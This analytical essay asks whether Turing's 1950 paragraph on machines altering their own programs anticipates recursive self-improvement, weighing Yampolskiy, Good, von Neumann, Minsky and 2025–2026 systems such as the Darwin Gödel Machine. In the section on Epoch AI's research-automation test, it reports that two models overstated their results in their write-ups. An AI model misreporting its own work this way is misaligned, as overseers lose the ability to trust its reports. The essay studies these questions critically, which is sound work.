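In the paragraph on page 449, Turing describes a machine that changes its own programs for the better. This looks like an early description of recursive self-improvement, in which a system improves itself and so gets better at making further improvements. But Turing doesn't say whether one improvement would make the next one easier, as recursive self-improvement requires.

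### Three kinds of change

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy distinguishes three kinds of change in *Analysis of Types of Self-Improving Software* (2015). Self-modification changes a program's code without improving it. Some computer viruses, for example, rewrite themselves so that detection software won't recognise them. Self-improvement makes a program perform better but leaves its basic method mostly unchanged, and the gains soon shrink. Recursive self-improvement can replace the whole method several times, and each version is better than the last at improving its successor. In *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (2015), he describes such a system as one that "gets better at getting better".

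Suppose that a system starts with an ability of 100 on some scale and improves itself ten times.

| Round | Gain of 10 each time | Gain of 10 per cent each time | Each gain half the one before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 110 | 110 | 110 |
| 2 | 120 | 121 | 115 |
| 3 | 130 | 133.1 | 117.5 |
| 10 | 200 | 259.4 | 119.98 |

A system whose gains halve each round never passes 120, because 10 + 5 + 2.5 + ... never exceeds 20. One that improves by 10 per cent each round gains nearly 24 points in the tenth. All three systems look the same after one round, so a single successful improvement is no evidence that gains will compound.

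Recursive self-improvement would produce the 10 per cent column if the system's skill at improving itself rose in proportion to its ability. Yampolskiy notes that the philosopher David Chalmers relied on an assumption of this kind, the "proportionality thesis", when he argued that a series of slightly better AI systems would lead to superintelligence. A team of engineers could produce the same column without recursion, by adding 10 per cent a year to a machine that contributed nothing. A system's progress could also slow even as it got better at improving itself, if the remaining improvements became harder to find faster than its skill grew. Yampolskiy expects a truly recursive system to escape diminishing returns, but this seems better treated as a prediction than as part of the definition.

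Yampolskiy's example of a compiler shows that a program can work on itself without being recursive in this sense. An optimising compiler translates programs and makes them run faster, and it can process its own code. He suggests that it might gain 20 per cent the first time, 3 per cent the second, and soon nothing. The compiler does its job more quickly, but it can't perform any new optimisations. For a similar reason, he doesn't count a system that merely acquires more memory, since it would have to invent a better kind of memory.

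### What page 449 contains and lacks

Turing's machine uses feedback to make its own programs serve a purpose better. That is self-improvement by Yampolskiy's definition and goes well beyond self-modification.

However, "more effectively" only compares the machine with its earlier self. Turing doesn't say that the second change would be bigger or easier than the first, or that the machine would ever outdo the people who built it. The office computer that switched sorting routines fits his description. It sorts faster after the switch, but it is no better at finding fast routines.

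Turing's paragraph doesn't rule out recursion. The machine could change the routine that makes the changes, and its purpose could be to write better programs. If a machine helped to write its own programs and used the results to get better at writing them, its gains might well compound. Turing mentions both abilities in consecutive sentences but doesn't combine them.

### Which of Turing's words later writers cite

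Writers on self-improving AI usually cite a different part of the article, the child machine on page 456. Yampolskiy quotes it at the start of both papers. Hall's *Self-improving AI* (2007) and *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) also cite it.

Turing's child machine was meant to save labour. He could write about a thousand digits of program a day, and estimated that sixty people working at this rate for fifty years might produce a program that played the imitation game well. He proposed instead to write a simple program for a child's mind, which teachers would then educate. He expected the first attempt to be poor, so an experimenter would teach one child machine, see how well it learned, and then try another. Turing compared this process to evolution, with the experimenter's judgement in place of natural selection. He hoped it would be faster than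 evolution, because an experimenter who found the cause of a weakness could probably think of a change to fix it.

Unlike page 449, this passage includes the improvement of the learner itself from one version to the next. But a person makes those improvements, and Turing's goal is an adult mind, with no further improvement after that. Yampolskiy uses the category "indirect" recursive improvement for people and software working together, though he doubts that it is really self-improvement while the people stay the same. Page 449 is closer to the modern idea in one respect, because the machine there makes the changes itself.

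Hall calls Turing's hope of a simple child machine "quite optimistic". Many AI researchers had gone further and called the idea of unlimited self-improvement the "bootstrap fallacy", because one learning program after another had stopped improving. One was Douglas Lenat's Eurisko, which could modify its own problem-solving rules but, according to Ren and colleagues, relied heavily on its user to remove the unproductive ones.

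Ren and colleagues count the child machine among the forerunners of self-improving AI, but classify the early learning systems, including Samuel's checkers program, as having fixed learning algorithms. They trace the idea of programs that manipulate their own code to the logician Kurt Gödel's 1931 work. Page 449 would have been a good source for that idea, since it discusses actual computers changing their own programs.

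Other writers quote a passage on page 454, where Turing compares minds to atomic piles, as people then called nuclear reactors. A neutron entering a pile below the critical size causes a disturbance that dies away, but in a larger pile the disturbance grows until it destroys the pile. Turing suggests that most human minds are "sub-critical", because an idea presented to them produces on average less than one idea in reply, but that in a few minds one idea may lead to a whole theory. He then asks, "Can a machine be made to be super-critical?"

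If each idea leads on average to r more, one idea from outside produces a total of 1 + r + r² + ... ideas, including itself. When r is less than 1, the total is 1/(1 − r), so it is 2 for r = 0.5 and 10 for r = 0.9. When r is 1 or more, the total has no limit. Page 449 lacks this compounding. But here the ideas multiply while the mind that has them stays the same, so the passage isn't about self-improvement. Turing doesn't answer his question, and he describes the comparison as a recitation "tending to produce belief", not a convincing argument.

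Muehlhauser's *AI Risk & Opportunity* (2012), a timeline of ideas about AI as a potential catastrophe, leaves out the 1950 article as an example of work concerned only with whether AI is possible. It includes Turing's 1951 talk, "Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory", in which he said that once machine thinking had started, "it would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers", and that people should at some stage expect machines to take control. The reasons he gave at that point were that machines wouldn't die and could sharpen their wits by talking to each other, and he didn't mention redesign.

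Writers on recursive self-improvement seem to quote the paragraph on page 449 rarely, if at all. It isn't one of the standard quotations, though the literature is large and some writers may have quoted it.

### Von Neumann, Good and Minsky

Yampolskiy writes that three other pioneers "echoed" Turing's approach, all in 1966. This can't be right about the mathematician John von Neumann, because the words Yampolskiy quotes come from lectures von Neumann gave at the University of Illinois in December 1949, ten months before Turing's article appeared. The book containing them came out in 1966, after von Neumann's death.

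Von Neumann wanted to know how a machine could build another as complicated as itself, since machines usually make simpler things. By "complicated" he meant what a machine can do, more than how many parts it has. In 1948 he suggested that machines below a minimum level of complication can build only simpler machines, while those above it can reproduce themselves or even build "higher entities". In 1949 he added that above this level the process "can become explosive".

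*Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) describes von Neumann's design for a self-reproducing machine. One part builds whatever machine a coded tape describes, a second copies the tape without interpreting it, and a third runs the other two in the right order. Given a tape that describes all three parts, the machine builds a duplicate of itself and attaches a copy of the tape. The self-printing program in Python works similarly. If the tape also describes an extra device, a random change to that part of the tape can give the machine's descendants a new ability. Von Neumann's design therefore allows machines to produce more capable machines, which Turing doesn't describe on page 449. But the changes are random, and no part of the machine works out which ones would help.

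The statistician I. J. Good came closer to Turing's subject. His *Review of D. R. Hartree, Calculating Instruments and Machines* (1951) suggested that a machine would probably go from being a man's intellectual inferior to being his superior "if the machine could do its own programming". Good's condition and conclusion are both stronger than those of Turing, who a few months earlier had spoken only of a machine that *helps* with its own programming.

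Good may have got the idea from Turing, as they had worked together on wartime codebreaking. But both may instead have been reacting to Hartree, since Good was reviewing a book by Hartree that Turing also discusses in his article.

By 1959, according to Muehlhauser's timeline, Good had written that people could put a good enough machine to work "designing an even better machine", and that an "explosion" would clearly follow. His better-known 1965 version of the argument defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human in all intellectual activities. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion.

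The first step of this argument is sound, given Good's definition. The explosion also depends on how much better each machine would be, which the definition doesn't specify. A long series of better machines could still follow the column that stays below 120. Turing's paragraph contains neither step, and it doesn't require a machine that is already better than people at everything.

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, expected in 1966 that "a rapid evolutionary process" would begin once programs had a genuine capacity to improve themselves. He wrote that as a machine improved both itself and its *model* of itself, people would begin to see the phenomena they call consciousness and intuition. This is the early statement that most resembles page 449, where Turing also mentions a machine that predicts the effect of changes to its own structure. But Turing doesn't say that the machine's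 predictions would improve, and he doesn't mention consciousness there.

### Self-improving systems in 2025 and 2026

The Darwin Gödel Machine, which researchers at the University of British Columbia and the company Sakana AI introduced in 2025, does very nearly what Turing described. It takes its name partly from the Gödel machine, a theoretical design by Jürgen Schmidhuber that would rewrite itself only after proving that the change was beneficial. The 2025 system tests its changes instead. It consists of coding agents, each of them a language model together with ordinary code that gives the model tools and organises its work. A round goes like this:

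1. The system picks an agent from an archive of earlier versions.
2. The agent writes a change to its own code.
3. The system scores the new agent on a set of programming tasks.
4. If the new agent still works, it joins the archive, even if its score is lower than its parent's.

The score rose from 20 to 50 per cent on SWE-bench, a collection of real software problems, and from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent on Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages.

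The agent's purpose here is programming, which is also how it changes itself, so a better agent might make better changes. Gains were smaller in a comparison run where the agent that wrote the changes stayed as it was at the start, which is some evidence of a recursive element. But the system could not change its language model, which supplied most of its ability, or the procedure for choosing agents from the archive. As Zhang and colleagues point out, the system also depends on benchmarks and standards that people designed. They conclude that no deployed system has convincingly reached Yampolskiy's third level.

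AI systems have also started to train other models. The Decoder reported in *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model* that Sol, given a fairly vague prompt, carried out Luna's post-training, the later stage that turns a raw model into a useful one. Luna was a smaller model, so Sol was not producing its own successor. In June 2026 Anthropic said that full recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs its successor without human help, had not been achieved but might come sooner than most institutions were prepared for.

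To design a better successor, a system would probably need to invent new training methods. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test of this ability by the research group Epoch AI. The researchers asked models to find a method that worked as well as Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a recent technique the models had never seen, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. After experiments costing thousands of dollars in computing time, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 per cent. Both models overstated their results in their write-ups, which is a bad sign for recursive self-improvement because it depends on a system's judgement of its own work.

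A comparison with one human invention can't show how far models are from automating research in general. The result may also soon be out of date. The following month, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that the abilities relevant to AI research were growing fast and becoming harder to measure.

### Is there an introspection threshold?

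Self-improvement in language models often levels off after a few rounds. Zhang and colleagues offer an explanation based on self-reference. They suggest that a system below some "introspection threshold" can improve itself only for a while, or with outside help, just as von Neumann's simpler machines could build only machines simpler than themselves. By introspection they mean the ability to simulate one's own operation well enough to find and correct faults. This is more demanding than the accurate self-reports that Lindsey and others tested, and it doesn't imply consciousness.

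Their formal model has three parts: a simulator f_T that runs a program for at most T steps, an evaluator V that judges the run, and a modifier M that returns altered code. Kleene's theorem, in the form {z}(x) = f(z, x), gives a program ω that applies all three to itself and outputs M(V(f_T(ω))), its successor. The successor can do the same, and so on. (In their main text Zhang and colleagues use another form of the theorem, which makes ω and its successor give the same outputs, so the change could at most save time. The definition in their appendix avoids this problem.)

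They then prove two main results about such programs. First, a program of this kind can reach any other program through a finite series of changes. Second, any finite system that can make every possible change to itself, without getting its own code from outside, must contain a description of itself and a mechanism for reading it. They conjecture from this that a system can keep modifying itself recursively only if it starts with this structure.

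The first result is weaker than it sounds. Its proof uses an evaluator that accepts every change, so it shows only that the program can become anything, including something much worse. Zhang and colleagues say that their model doesn't guarantee better performance.

The proof of the second result has a gap. It assumes that a system that can edit any part of itself must also be able to write out its whole code, since the edited version contains all the unchanged parts. But a stored-program computer can change one number and leave the rest where it is. The office computer altered position 1200 without copying anything else. A machine could do this at any position in its store without an internal description of itself.

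Zhang and colleagues also count a program as dependent on external support if the computer's operating system lets it read its own code. That may be a reasonable definition of autonomy, but it doesn't seem to determine whether improvements compound. A system that can read its code from a file, write a better version and test it could presumably continue for as long as it kept finding improvements.

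Hall argues that the scientific community has no apparent upper limit on what it can learn, and that science and technology have improved themselves through positive feedback. Yet no scientist has a complete description of a human brain, let alone of the whole community. Hall's argument is about people, who can't rewrite their brains, but it suggests that gains can build up for a long time without complete self-knowledge.

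A more modest version of the idea is plausible. A system that can predict the effects of its changes should waste less time on bad ones, and poor self-evaluation could well explain why some of these attempts level off. Zhang and colleagues also mention that quality declines when models train on the output of earlier models, a separate cause that could affect even a system with perfect self-knowledge. One could test the modest version by giving otherwise similar systems better or worse models of themselves and comparing how long their gains last. Zhang and colleagues instead survey existing studies, and say they don't intend the survey as a direct test of their theory.
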